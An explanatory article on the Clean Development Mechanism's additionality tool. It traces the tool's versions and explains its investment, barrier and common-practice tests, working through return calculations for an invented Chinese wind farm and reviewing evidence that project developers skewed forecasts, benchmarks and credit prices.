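# The Clean Development Mechanism's additionality tool: its investment, barrier and common-practice tests

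## What is the additionality tool, and what was it meant to prove?

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is a United Nations carbon-credit programme set up under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A firm in a developing country that cut greenhouse gas emissions could sell a credit for each tonne to buyers in richer countries, who counted the credits towards their own emission targets. The firm first had to show that it would not have made the cut anyway. The additionality tool is a step-by-step procedure for making that argument, and the programme's governing body first adopted it in October 2004.

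By November 2025 the programme had 7,830 registered projects and had issued more than 2,457 million credits, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), the record of the yearly meeting at which the Kyoto states oversee it. (UNFCCC stands for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change.)

### Who sells, who buys and who checks

The project developer, the firm applying for credits, first writes a public application called a project design document (PDD). In it, the developer describes the planned wind farm or landfill gas plant and argues that it is additional. An auditing firm accredited by the programme (a "designated operational entity") then checks the document. The CDM Executive Board's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2025) records 28 accredited auditors in July 2025. The Executive Board ("the Board"),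 which has ten members elected by the Kyoto states, registers or rejects the project. Once the project is running, an auditor verifies how much it has reduced emissions, and the Board issues credits called certified emission reductions, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The main buyers were governments with Kyoto targets and companies in their countries. By November 2025 national registries had cancelled or retired more than 1,428 million credits, meaning that buyers had used them up. Buyers with no target to meet, who offset their emissions voluntarily, account for almost 192 million more. In July 2025 sellers on the programme's online platform were asking from $0.25 to $30 per credit.

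A credit is a permit to emit. It does no harm if the seller's emissions cut is real, and a simple example shows what happens if it isn't. Suppose the treaty caps a buyer at 1,000 tonnes a year, and the buyer purchases 100 credits and emits 1,100 tonnes. The credits come from a wind farm that cuts the emissions of the seller's power grid from 500 tonnes to 400.

| | Buyer | Seller's grid | Total |
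|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm needs the credits: no credits sold | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Wind farm needs the credits: credits sold | 1,100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Wind farm goes ahead regardless: no credits sold | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Wind farm goes ahead regardless: credits sold | 1,100 | 400 | 1,500 |

If the wind farm needed the credits to get built, the trade leaves total emissions unchanged and moves the cut to wherever it is cheapest. If the developer would have built it anyway, the buyer emits 100 tonnes more and the seller cuts nothing extra, so the trade raises total emissions by 100 tonnes.

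Once the credits have changed hands, the two wind farms look the same. In both cases, the buyer emits 1,100 tonnes and the grid emits 400. The farms differ only in what would have happened without the incentive, and people can only infer this counterfactual, not observe it. A project has additionality if it would not have happened without the incentive. The same question arises about other good deeds that somebody rewards or applauds, such as a safety measure that an AI company pledges but might have taken anyway.

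The calculation also shows why a test that is too strict does less harm to the climate than one that is too lax. If the Board had wrongly rejected the wind farm that needed credits, the total would have stayed at 1,500 tonnes, and the buyer would have had to make a more expensive cut at home. Wrongly accepting the other wind farm adds 100 tonnes of emissions. This is a reason to want a strict test, but project developers and buyers have little cause to share it.

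### The order of the tests in version 7

The Board adopted version 7, the current text of the Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, on 23 November 2012. A developer proposing a new methodology (the rulebook for one type of project) may suggest another way to show additionality. Once an approved methodology includes the tool, every project under that methodology must use it.

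Step 0 is optional. A developer who shows that the project is the first of its kind has demonstrated additionality and skips the remaining steps. Separate guidelines define "first of its kind" for four broad classes of measure (switching fuel, switching technology, destroying methane and avoiding methane formation). For any other measure, the developer proposes a method.

In Step 1 the developer lists the realistic alternatives that would deliver the same output or service. The list must include the project itself without CDM registration and, where it applies, continuing as before. What is realistic depends on the investor, so a coal plant may be an alternative for a public utility but not for an independent wind company. The developer then removes every alternative that breaks a binding law, unless the authorities systematically fail to enforce that law and non-compliance is widespread.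 If only the project remains, it is not additional, because the law would have required it anyway. A landfill operator therefore cannot sell credits for capturing methane as the law requires, but can go on to the next step if that law is widely ignored and systematically unenforced. For renewable power plants that feed a grid, the Board reduced this step to naming one credible alternative more attractive than the project.

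The developer then chooses the investment test (Step 2), the barrier test (Step 3), or both. In the investment test, the developer argues that without income from credits, the project would be either less financially attractive than some alternative or not worth investing in at all. In the barrier test, the developer argues that something other than poor returns, such as a lack of trained technicians, would prevent the project but leave at least one alternative open.

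A project that fails the investment test is not additional unless the developer also runs the barrier test and passes it, but under version 7 of the Clean Development Mechanism tool, passing the investment test can't rescue a project that fails the barrier test. In practice, this rule is little obstacle to developers because they don't have to submit both tests. A developer with weak evidence of barriers but a favourable investment analysis can submit only the analysis.

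Letting developers choose which test to pass makes it easier for ordinary projects to qualify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each test wrongly passes one ordinary project in five, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If developers had to pass both tests, 4% of ordinary projects would qualify (0.2 × 0.2). If they needed to pass only one, 36% would (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The example shows only the direction of the effect, since the real error rates are a matter for evidence and the errors are surely related to some degree.

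There is still a case for offering a choice between the investment and barrier tests. Some projects look profitable on paper but do not happen because no bank in the country will lend for them or nobody there can service the machines. An investment test alone would exclude these projects. Others face no obstacle except a poor return, and would fail a barrier test that does not count poor returns as a barrier.

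Step 4, the common-practice check, is meant to catch non-additional projects that passed the earlier tests. The developer looks for similar activities already under way in the country, excluding other CDM projects. If there are any, the developer must identify an essential distinction, such as a subsidy that has since ended, that explains why they went ahead without credits and this project would not. Without such a distinction, the project is common practice and therefore not additional, even if it passed the investment or barrier test. This is the only check that every project must undergo, unless it is the first of its kind.

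### How the Board arrived at this order

The Methodologies Panel, which advised the CDM Executive Board, drafted the tool from individual methodologies, collecting arguments that developers had already tried. The Board took comments on the draft for two weeks in September 2004 and received thirty. The Board's *Compilation of public comments on draft consolidated tools* sets them beside the passages they criticize.

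Much of the anger was about the draft's first step, which required developers of projects that had already started to produce evidence, preferably official, that the prospect of credits had played a role in their decision to go ahead. One commenter wanted the step removed, arguing that a start date is a condition of eligibility and proves nothing about additionality. Others defended developers who had started early. In September 2004 it was still uncertain whether the Kyoto Protocol would come into force, and a company answerable to its shareholders could hardly have put on record that an investment depended on it. An early project would fail, even if an identical later one qualified, because it lacked a document that nobody had required at the time.

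One commenter defended the step as fundamental, arguing that a plant already running, with no trace of the CDM in its planning, "can certainly not be regarded as additional". This is hard to fault, since an incentive that a firm never considered cannot have influenced its decision. But a firm could mention credits in its board minutes and still intend to build without them, so evidence that it had considered the CDM could not prove that a project was additional.

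Several commenters also objected to a sentence that allowed alternative methods only if they were "systematic and consistent with this tool". The CDM Executive Board made concessions on both points. The first version of its *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, of October 2004, omits the consistency condition. It adds corporate documents to the official ones that count as evidence of early intent, in wording close to one commenter's suggestion. It also limits the opening step to developers who want credits for the period before registration.

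That first version ran from Step 0 to Step 5. Steps 1 to 4 were recognisably those of 2012, and already included the choice between the investment and barrier tests. Being the first of its kind was only one example of a barrier and did not excuse a project from the other steps. In Step 5, the developer had to explain how registration, with the credit income and other benefits it brought, would overcome the poor return or the barrier and so enable the project to go ahead.

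In February 2007, the Board removed the first and last of the tool's six steps in version 3. The version history in the 2012 text records this as "Removed Step-0 and Step-5 from Tool and other small changes done". Step 0 was largely obsolete by then, because only projects submitted before the end of 2005 could claim credits for the period before registration. The instructions for the PDD still require developers to address a project's early start. Removing Step 5 mattered more, because it ended the requirement that a developer relying on the investment test explain how credits would make the difference. Version 7 keeps a trace of that requirement only in the barrier test.

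As part of the same revision, the CDM Executive Board's *Draft revised tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, written for the February 2007 meeting, added a paragraph telling auditors to assess the reliability of all data, assumptions and documents that developers put forward and to record what they had checked. Version 7 also includes this instruction. Because developers hire the auditors, however, the auditors may not press them very hard.

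From 2008 the Board mostly kept the order of the steps and changed their content. It added guidance on investment analysis in July 2008 and revised it a month later. In June 2011 it moved that guidance into a separate document and pointed developers to new guidelines on barriers. Rules on first-of-their-kind projects and on common practice followed in November 2011. Version 7, from 2012, refers to the latest guidelines on each, so a good deal of what decides a case is in the guidelines rather than the tool itself.

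Version 7 also came late, after more than half of all CDM registrations. The Board's annual report records 8,246 registrations over the life of the programme, including bundles of small projects, and 4,576 of them date from before September 2012. Any of those 4,576 that used the tool used an earlier version.

### Where the tool stands in 2026

The CDM no longer registers projects. In 2021 the Kyoto states decided against registering any project, or issuing any credits, for emission cuts made after 31 December 2020, according to slides from the UNFCCC secretariat (2022). The Board reports 39 registrations in the year to August 2021, ten provisional ones the following year, and none since.

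At their meeting in Belém, Brazil, on 22 November 2025, the states also set an end to the issuing and cancelling of credits for older emission cuts. The deadline for developers to request credits passed on 30 June 2026. All cancellations end on 31 December 2026, as do transfers of credits to the programme's successor, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions on Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* identifies as the Article 6.4 mechanism of the Paris Agreement. On 1 July 2027 the registry's administrator will delete any credits on which developers still owe fees, and then close the registry. The states have been unable to trade Kyoto units since September 2023, and the International Emissions Trading Association, an industry body, called the closure "long overdue" in a note on the Belém talks (IETA, 2025).

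In the Belém decision, the states immediately stopped all revisions to methodologies and tools, along with requests to clarify approved ones. Version 7 of the additionality tool therefore cannot be revised, and readers can no longer ask the Board to clarify ambiguous paragraphs.

But the decision binds only the UN programme. Private carbon standards, including Verra's Verified Carbon Standard and the Gold Standard, have long drawn on CDM methodologies and their accompanying tools. The organisation behind each standard decides which of these it still accepts, so the additionality tool may well remain in use after the Board that wrote it is gone.

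## How does the investment test decide that a project would not pay?

A developer who picks the investment test compares what the project would earn without selling any credits with what an alternative would earn or what investors usually expect. The developer must show the calculations in enough detail for a reader to repeat them. A companion document, the UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, gives the rules for these calculations and had reached version 12 by November 2022.

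### Three ways to make the comparison

If neither the project nor its alternatives would bring in any money apart from credits, the developer uses simple cost analysis, which means listing the costs and showing that at least one alternative is cheaper. For example, a chemical plant may emit a greenhouse gas that nobody wants to buy. Venting the gas costs nothing, so it is cheaper than a project to destroy the gas, which would need equipment and fuel.

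A project that would earn income besides carbon credits needs a fuller method. In an investment comparison, the developer calculates the same financial indicator for the project and each alternative, using the same assumptions unless there is good evidence for a difference. The indicator can be a rate of return or the cost of a unit of output. For example, a utility that needs a new power station might compare the cost of a kilowatt-hour from wind with one from coal. If coal is cheaper, the wind farm passes the investment test because it is not the most financially attractive choice.

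In benchmark analysis, the developer calculates the return on the project alone and compares it with a benchmark, the return below which the test treats a project as unattractive to investors. Developers have used this method far more than the other two. Version 7 of the tool lets them choose between benchmark analysis and investment comparison, and benchmark analysis is convenient because a wind company, for example, doesn't need to know what a coal plant would cost.

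The choice between a benchmark analysis and a comparison of investments can change the result. Suppose a factory has to replace a worn-out boiler. An efficient model would return 7% on its cost and a standard model 5%, and the benchmark is 8%. A benchmark analysis would find the efficient boiler unattractive, although the factory has to buy one of the two and the efficient one is the better buy. The CDM's successor, the Article 6.4 mechanism, has a stricter rule in its own version of the UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, in force since 30 October 2025. Developers may use a benchmark only if the sole alternative is to carry on as before without investing, so the factory would have to compare the two boilers.

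### Net present value and internal rate of return

Money that arrives later is worth less to an investor than money today, because money today could be earning a return elsewhere. If that return is 8% a year, CNY 108 next year is worth CNY 100 now. Net present value (NPV) applies this discount to each year of a project's life and adds up the results:

NPV = −C + A₁/(1 + r) + A₂/(1 + r)² + … + Aₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

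C is the initial cost, A₁ to Aₙ are the net income in each year, n is the number of years and r is the discount rate. If the NPV is positive, the project earns more than r.

The internal rate of return (IRR) is the discount rate at which the NPV comes to exactly zero:

0 = −C + A₁/(1 + IRR) + A₂/(1 + IRR)² + … + Aₙ/(1 + IRR)ⁿ

A spreadsheet finds a project's internal rate of return (IRR) by trial and error. For a project that costs money at the start and earns money afterwards, the IRR is above the benchmark exactly when the net present value (NPV) at the benchmark rate is positive.

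The IRR has two versions. The project IRR measures the return on the whole investment and ignores how the developer finances it. The equity IRR measures the return on the owners' own money and counts loan repayments and interest as costs. If the developer can borrow at less than the project earns, the equity IRR is higher than the project IRR. Owners also expect a higher return than lenders do, because lenders get paid first. Comparing a project IRR with the return shareholders expect would therefore make the project look worse than it is. UNFCCC rules require the benchmark to match the type of IRR.

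In the calculation, the developer leaves out income from credits but includes subsidies, uses after-tax cash flows, and ignores money spent before the decision to invest. The inputs must be those available when the developer made that decision, so an auditor can't use a later rise in power prices to show that the project was profitable. The analysis should cover the plant's working life. A developer who chooses a shorter period must cover at least ten years and include the plant's remaining value at the end.

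### Where the benchmark comes from

Version 7 of the Clean Development Mechanism tool gives five possible sources for a benchmark:

- government bond rates plus a premium for risk, with support from an independent financial expert or published official data;
- the cost of borrowing and the return on capital that bankers and private equity funds require for comparable projects;
- the company's own average cost of capital, but only if no other company could carry out the project and the company has consistently used the same benchmark before;
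- a benchmark that the government has approved, where investors use it for their decisions;
- any other indicator that the developer can justify, if none of these applies.

The benchmark and the other inputs must reflect market standards, not one firm's profit expectations or attitude to risk. This is because, according to UNFCCC guidance, one investor's reluctance does not show that a project needs credits if another company could develop it. An exception applies when no other company could develop the project, such as when a factory upgrades its own process. Even then, the company must provide a board or shareholder resolution, and the auditor must review at least three years of its accounts.

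Most companies know what return they want, but they found it hard to justify the exact figure. According to a note by the UNFCCC Methodologies Panel, this complicated the auditing and registration of projects. In June 2011 the Board therefore added a table of default returns on equity. Each default is the sum of a risk-free rate, a premium for holding shares and a premium for the country's risk, with a small adjustment for some sectors. In the 2022 table, after inflation, the risk-free rate is 3.9% and the premium for holding shares is 2.8%. With the country premium, the default for an energy project is 7.69% in China, 9.77% in India, 10.91% in Brazil and 23.48% in Zambia.

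A wind farm that earned its owners 10% after inflation would thus look attractive in China but not in Brazil. This difference makes sense if investors face those risks and expect a higher return for them, but less sense if the likely owner is a state company that will accept a lower one.

For a project IRR, the developer can blend the cost of equity with the cost of debt to get a weighted average cost of capital (WACC):

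WACC = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × cost of debt × (1 − tax rate)

The tax term is there because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits. If there is no information on how companies in the sector finance themselves, the developer may assume half equity and half debt.

### A wind farm just below the benchmark

Take an invented wind farm in China. It costs CNY 400m to build and sells 105,000 MWh a year at CNY 0.50 per kWh, which brings in CNY 52.5m. Yearly costs, including tax, come to CNY 15.5m, leaving CNY 37m. After 20 years the turbines are worth nothing. Since the net income is the same every year, the equation for the IRR shortens to

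400 = 37 × [1 − (1 + IRR)⁻²⁰] / IRR

and the answer is about 6.7%.

Developers of Chinese wind farms usually used a benchmark of 8%. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016) plots the returns of a group of projects that did so. The farm is unattractive by that benchmark because its NPV at 8% is about −CNY 36.7m.

If each megawatt-hour saves 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the farm also earns 94,500 credits a year, worth CNY 9.45m at CNY 100 each. Selling credits for all 20 years raises the IRR to about 9.8%, while selling them for only the first ten raises it to about 8.9%. Either way, the credits lift the IRR above the benchmark, so the case for additionality looks good.

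But the 6.7% depends on forecasts, so the developer also has to show how it would change if those forecasts are wrong. Under version 12 of the UNFCCC rules, the developer varies every input that makes up more than 20% of total costs or total revenues. As a starting point, the range should run from 10% below the forecast to 10% above it. Smaller inputs stay fixed unless the auditor thinks one could make a material difference.

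The Board has since replaced version 12, and version 14.0 of the UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (2024) has been in force since 31 May 2024. The sensitivity rule very probably carried over, since all the revisions from 2016 to 2022 dealt with the default returns on equity and the countries where developers may calculate their own. The UNFCCC's draft *Investment analysis* for the successor mechanism also states in its cover note that its default approach comes from the CDM, and the adopted text has the same 20% and 10% figures.

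Over 20 years the wind farm costs CNY 710m, 56% for construction and 44% for running costs. Its only revenue is from power sales. The developer therefore has to vary construction costs, running costs and revenue from power sales.

| Case | Net income per year (CNY m) | IRR | Compared with 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, no credits | 37.0 | 6.7% | Below |
| Running costs 10% lower, no credits | 38.6 | 7.3% | Below |
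| Construction cost 10% lower, no credits | 37.0 | 8.1% | Above |
| Revenue 10% higher, no credits | 42.3 | 8.5% | Above |
| Base case with credits for 20 years | 46.5 | 9.8% | Above |

The finding that the farm would not pay is fragile, because two of the three variations make it attractive without any credits. Revenue 7.1% above the forecast would be enough, as would a construction cost 9.2% below it. A 5% increase in revenue combined with a 5% lower construction cost would also be enough, giving an IRR of 8.3%.

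Under the CDM's rules, the wind farm can still pass. The auditor has to judge how likely the better scenarios are compared with the developer's forecast, taking into account that inputs may move together. The developer might argue that the power price is fixed by contract and that the wind measurements are sound. These may be good answers, but the outcome depends on the auditor's opinion about the future. Under the UNFCCC rules for the successor mechanism, the wind farm would fail, because a project is not additional if any of the required variations takes it to the benchmark.

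The benchmark is just as open to dispute as the forecasts. Suppose the developer used the WACC in place of 8%. Start with the 2022 default for the cost of equity in China, 7.69%, and add 2% for inflation to get 9.69%. With half the money borrowed at 5% and a tax rate of 25% (the inflation, interest and tax figures are all assumptions), the WACC is

0.5 × 9.69% + 0.5 × 5% × 0.75 = 6.7%

This is almost exactly the farm's IRR, so the project is borderline even before anyone varies the assumptions. Version 7 does not rank official benchmarks against those based on the cost of capital, so a developer with evidence for both has good reason to present the higher. The successor mechanism is again stricter. If other companies could build the project, the developer must use the more conservative of the market's benchmark and the company's own, which in practice is the lower.

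The investment test depends on the developer being honest, and its inputs are easy to skew. Point Carbon (2010), a carbon-market research firm, called any test based on Chinese power prices inherently contestable because the state has so much influence over them.

### Does a poor return mean that the credits changed the decision?

If the auditor accepts every figure, the developer has shown that the wind farm would earn less than investors in that market usually want. To conclude that the farm is additional, we also have to believe that nobody would have built it for a 6.7% return, and that the prospect of credits made somebody build it.

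Developers sometimes build projects that earn less than the benchmark. Point Carbon describes large state-owned companies in China bidding below-market prices for wind projects, partly to meet government quotas for renewable energy. A company with a quota may well build our wind farm without credits. The rule that inputs must reflect the market is useful because it stops a developer from claiming to need a 15% return, but it makes this problem worse, since a correct calculation can still be poor evidence of what the actual owner would have done.

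The UNFCCC rules for the successor mechanism partly address this problem by limiting the investment test to settings where investors decide mainly on financial grounds. They give a public metro system as an example of a project the test does not cover. A city may build a metro at a loss because people need to get to work, so a negative return would not show whether the city needed credits to go ahead.

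Developers had to explain separately, in Step 5 of the original tool, whether the credits made the difference. Under version 2 of the tool, from November 2005, a project that failed that step was not additional, whatever its return.

A developer who uses the investment test must show that the project falls below the benchmark without credits. The developer no longer has to show that credits would raise the project above the benchmark, because the Board deleted that step in February 2007.

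The wind farm needs about CNY 40 per credit to reach an IRR of 8%. If credits sell for only CNY 20, they bring in CNY 1.9m a year and raise the IRR from 6.7% to 7.4%, so the farm remains unattractive even with credits. If the developer builds it anyway, it probably never required an 8% return. Yet the farm passes the investment test just as it would at CNY 100 per credit, because the test does not consider the credit price.

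A competent consultant could probably have satisfied the old step with a few paragraphs, though, because Version 2 required only an explanation, with no calculation and no minimum effect. The benefits it accepted included lower exchange-rate risk and the arrival of new investors willing to accept a lower return. It also listed the cut in emissions, which is what the credits are for but does not improve a project's finances.

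There are also reasons to leave credit prices out. A developer who decides to build in 2006 can only guess what a credit will sell for in 2012, and a rule that depends on the guess encourages developers to guess high. Registration can also help a project in ways that don't show up in its IRR. For example, a bank might be more willing to lend to a project that has some income in a foreign currency.

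Still, the test has a serious gap unless it links the credits to the decision to invest. UNFCCC rules for the successor mechanism have restored that link by requiring developers who use a benchmark or an investment comparison to provide "credible evidence" that the income from credits enables the project to go ahead. At CNY 20 per credit, the wind farm would struggle to provide such evidence.

### How much do the credits add?

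One way to measure the link is to subtract the IRR without credits from the IRR with them. This gain is known in the literature as ΔIRR. For the wind farm at CNY 100 per credit, ΔIRR is 9.8% minus 6.7%, or about 3.1 percentage points.

In *Investment Additionality in the CDM* (2010), a paper from the British carbon-accounting firm Ecometrica, Au Yong calculated how much credits raised the returns of 222 registered projects. In 26% of them, or about 58 projects, credits added less than 2 percentage points. The median gain was much higher for landfill gas and biogas than for wind and hydropower. The Board had registered all 222, treating projects that gained little from credits in the same way as those that depended on them.

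Au Yong concluded that it is hard to be sure the projects with small gains needed the credits, and proposed a minimum gain of, for example, 2 points. The Board would reject any project below that minimum unless the developer could prove additionality another way.

ΔIRR measures how strong an incentive credits provide, but not whether the project needed it. If investors require 8%, a project that returns 7.5% needs only half a point from credits, while one that already returns 15% doesn't need the 5 points that credits might add. A minimum gain therefore can't establish additionality by itself and could only supplement the benchmark.

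The better argument for a minimum is that a small gain from credits can't be distinguished from an ordinary forecasting error. In the wind farm example, a 10% error in revenue moves the IRR by about 1.8 points, and a 10% error in construction costs moves it by 1.4. If the credits add less than 2 points, an outsider can't tell from the figures whether the project needed them or the developer was a little pessimistic. Errors of this size hardly matter when credits add 10 points.

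A fixed threshold would also cause problems. At CNY 50 per credit, our wind farm's return rises from 6.7% to 8.3%. The credits take it over the benchmark, as they are supposed to, but the Board would reject the project because the gain is only 1.6 points. The farm needs about CNY 64 per credit to gain the required 2 points, so approval would depend on the price the developer assumed. The Board would have to prescribe a price, or developers would soon choose prices that let their projects pass.

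The threshold would probably still do more good than harm, since wrongly accepting a project damages the climate more than wrongly rejecting one. But it would mostly affect wind and hydropower, which governments hosting CDM projects were keen to promote.

### Projects with no income except credits

The investment test is strongest in the simplest case, where credits are the only income. Without them, the chemical plant that destroys its waste gas has costs every year and no income from the project, so the NPV is negative at any discount rate, whether investors want 8% or 12%. The project would still lose money if equipment turned out 10% or even 50% cheaper than expected. With no income, it also has no IRR, so there is no baseline from which to calculate ΔIRR.

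This also makes a poor return stronger evidence that a company would not have gone ahead without credits. A company might build a wind farm for slightly less than the usual return, but it has no commercial reason to spend money on destroying a gas that it can vent for free. If it does so after registering for credits, the credits are by far the most likely reason. Cames and colleagues judged industrial gas projects likely to be additional as long as no policy promotes or requires the emission cuts, and most energy projects unlikely to be additional.

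Step 1 of the tool is meant to catch emission cuts that the law requires, but public money can also make credits unnecessary. UNFCCC rules for the successor mechanism give the example of a clean technology that costs $100 per unit of output when the dirty one costs $60. Suppose the government has promised to pay whatever difference remains. Without credits, it pays $40. If credits bring in $10, it pays $30, and the company does the same thing in both cases. The credits are real income for a project that would lose money without help, but their only effect is to save the government $10.

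Few projects qualify for simple cost analysis, and some that seem to qualify do not. A landfill operator who captures methane and burns it off earns nothing from the gas, but could instead use it to generate electricity and sell it, which in some places would pay for itself. The successor mechanism's rules therefore exclude such a landfill from simple cost analysis. The operator must compare the two investments, which requires forecasting electricity prices for the next 20 years.

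## How did project developers get profitable projects through the investment test?

A developer could get a profitable project through the investment test by understating its return or by comparing it with a higher benchmark. Both were possible because developers knew far more about their sites and costs than an auditor or the Board did. Cames and colleagues regard this imbalance as inherent in carbon crediting. The imbalance also makes cheating hard to prove, because a low forecast in a PDD may be a lie, a cautious estimate or a mistake, and only the developer knows which unless a second set of figures comes to light. Most of the evidence therefore consists of suspicious patterns across many projects.

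### Several small errors in the same direction

The least conspicuous method is to make every forecast slightly pessimistic. The invented Chinese wind farm has a stated return of 6.7%, below its benchmark of 8%. Its developer might privately expect 5% more output than the PDD states, and 5% lower construction and yearly costs.

| | In the PDD | What the developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year (MWh) | 105,000 | 110,250 |
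| Construction cost (CNY m) | 400 | 380 |
| Yearly costs, including tax (CNY m) | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Net income per year (CNY m) | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| IRR without credits | 6.7% | 8.6% |

The developer would build this farm without credits, but on paper its return falls well short of the 8% benchmark. Correcting only one of the three false figures still leaves the IRR below 8%. It rises to 7.6% with the true output, 7.4% with the true construction cost, and 7.0% with the true yearly costs. To reject the farm, an auditor has to catch both the false output and the false construction cost, because correcting any other pair also leaves the return below the benchmark.

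Honest engineers could easily disagree by 5% about how much the wind will blow. Cames and colleagues point out that in real projects, small changes to several inputs, each well within the range of similar projects, can add up to a large change in the stated return. Some inputs are more reliable than others. A signed contract with a turbine supplier probably reflects the price the developer will pay, but the future price of biomass fuel or electricity is very uncertain.

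The sensitivity analysis is supposed to protect against this, but it measures how much the return changes when only one forecast is wrong. The developer's private estimate of the return, 8.6%, is higher than the result of any single 10% variation, because three 5% errors in the same direction raise the return more than one 10% error.

The rules allowed developers to vary several inputs together but did not require it. In a random sample of 30 projects, Cames and colleagues found none that did. Nearly all the developers also dismissed as implausible even the standard variations of up to 10% in a single input, although inputs often differ by more than that between similar projects. This shows that the safeguard was weak, but not that the developers were dishonest, since someone with accurate figures also has little reason to do more than the rules require.

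PDDs did become easier to check. In 2007, fewer than half of the PDDs in an earlier sample gave detailed cost and revenue data, compared with more than 80% in the later sample. A reader could repeat the calculation in a typical later PDD and find it correct, but this would not expose false inputs. The arithmetic in the table above, for example, is correct in both columns. Finding false inputs takes outside information or a comparison of many projects, and researchers have since used statistical methods to look for under-reported returns.

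There is also some evidence that developers did not routinely understate output and overstate costs. If they had, wind farms should on the whole have done better than forecast, but Lam et al. (2016) found that Chinese wind power was more expensive than anticipated. However, expectations for a whole industry are not the same as the forecasts in project design documents, and individual developers could have cheated even if the average result was disappointing.

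### Choosing the benchmark

A developer could raise the benchmark instead of lowering the return, but Chinese wind developers hardly ever did. According to Cames and colleagues, 99% of them used a benchmark of 8%, a figure from government rules of 2002 or 2003 on the economic assessment of power-plant retrofits. Developers of biomass plants used it almost as often. The benchmark was 10% for 71% of hydropower projects, taken from a 1995 code for small hydropower, and 8% for the rest.

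Developers had a wider choice of benchmarks for Chinese plants that generate power from waste gas or heat. The most common were 12% and 13%, but 16% of projects used a benchmark of 18%, which was the internal cost of capital of one company, Conch Cement. With a benchmark that high, a plant returning 15% counts as unattractive and passes the test. The plant may really be unattractive to its owner, since a cement company that can earn 18% by making more cement has a good reason to turn down a 15% investment in waste heat. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company really requires that return or chose the figure to pass the test.

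In India most developers used rates of return set by their own companies. The benchmarks for Indian wind farms varied more than the Chinese ones and were higher on average. Company rates are easier to manipulate, but they are meant to reflect the return the actual investor requires, which is the right benchmark for the test. Nobody could inflate the Chinese figure, but Cames and colleagues found no reason to think it matched the return that investors in Chinese wind farms demanded.

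Gang He and Richard Morse of Stanford University examined the PDDs of all 143 Chinese wind projects registered by the end of 2009. In *Lessons from controversy (1)*, they point out that the government never explained how it had arrived at 8%, and that developers kept using it through years of reform in the power sector. They think developers chose it innocently, because earlier projects had passed with 8% and there was no better public figure.

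He and Morse also noticed that almost none of the 143 developers had compared wind with coal, although coal supplied about 80% of China's electricity. One reason was that government policy restricted building coal plants below 135 MW, the size range a wind farm would compete with. Another was that reliable returns for coal power were hard to find. Those returns could be negative in years when coal was expensive, so a subsidised wind farm might well have looked like the better investment and failed the test. Benchmark analysis let developers avoid this comparison. He and Morse do not blame them for avoiding it, since a loss-making industry is an unreasonable standard for judging what investors want.

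A high benchmark does not always change the result. In Vietnam, 60% of power projects used a benchmark above 12.75%, the Board's default for the country. But only 5% of the projects had a return above 12.75% without credits, so requiring the default would have changed the outcome for very few of them.

### Choosing the credit price

The investment test does not use credit prices, but most developers still reported the return with credits. Many had read the old Step 5 as requiring them to show that credits made the project attractive.

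Cames and colleagues plotted the returns with and without credits for the Chinese wind farms that used the 8% benchmark. Most developers stated a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. Very few returns with credits were just below 8%, while many were at 8% or barely above it.

The study then recalculated the returns with a price of €10 per credit, the median for all registered projects. Many farms no longer reached 8%. About 70 of these had developers who had stated returns of only 4% to 6% without credits and had assumed prices as high as €17. Some Indian wind farms would also have missed their benchmarks at €10; the median developer had assumed €14. More than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects in the study would have missed theirs too. Their developers had assumed a median price of €15.50 and as much as €30, compared with a median of €10 for the other Vietnamese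 projects.

If a developer understates a project's return too much in the PDD, a high credit price can still make the decision to build look sensible, though it can't make a profitable project look unprofitable. With a return of 6.7%, our wind farm needs CNY 40 per credit to reach 8%. If the developer had reported 5%, it would need about CNY 91, and at 4%, about CNY 120.

The cluster just above 8% could have several innocent explanations. One, which Cames and colleagues mention themselves, is that developers may have dropped projects whose returns would have stayed below the benchmark even with credits, so these never appeared in the data. If mediocre sites are more common than good ones, this alone would leave many projects just above the benchmark.

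The same kind of selection could explain the high prices. A developer who expected €17 per credit had reason to take on a poor site that a developer expecting €10 would turn down. We would then see low returns and high credit prices together, even if everyone was honest.

The state's pricing policy could also make wind farms' returns cluster. Until shortly before 2010, the Chinese government set the price of wind power to cover costs plus a reasonable profit. If officials aimed for a similar profit at every farm, returns without credits would be similar, and credits would raise them by similar amounts.

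Credit prices rose until the middle of 2008 and then collapsed. Developers' price assumptions broadly followed the market until 2010. When prices fell further, developers expected a recovery, as did professional forecasters. Judging every project by a price of €10 ignores that a higher price looked reasonable in early 2008. Overall, developers did not systematically exaggerate credit prices, although a small group assumed very high ones.

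Cames and colleagues think the Chinese figures strongly suggest that some developers chose prices to reach 8%, but they call the Vietnamese figures "not definitive evidence of gaming". The more cautious verdict seems right for both. To settle the matter, we would need to know what the developers of those 70 farms told someone with no stake in additionality, such as a bank.

### One set of figures for the bank, another for the Board

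Barbara Haya, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this question in India's electricity sector. Legal Planet's *An Important New Working Paper Series* (2009) introduced her 2009 paper, which draws on that research, as evidence that the CDM is fatally flawed. According to Cames and colleagues' summary of her findings, some developers gave lenders different values for key inputs than they used in their CDM applications. Some also reported preparing one version of the investment analysis for the CDM and another for raising money.

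A banker gave a similar account at a CDM seminar in Mumbai, according to a 2008 US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2011. River Resource Hub's *WikiLeaks Cable Highlights High Level CDM Scam in India* identifies him as Somak Ghosh, head of corporate finance at the Indian lender Yes Bank. He said that developers drew up two balance sheets, one to show the bank that the project was viable without credits and one to show that it was not.

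Carbon Market Watch's *Wikileaks confirms Indian projects are non-additional* (2011) takes this to mean that banks do not finance truly additional projects, because registration is too uncertain for a loan to depend on it. If a bank lends only to projects that can do without credits, this is a strong argument that the projects relying on its loans are not additional. It doesn't cover companies that pay for projects with their own funds, or banks that give some weight to income from credits.

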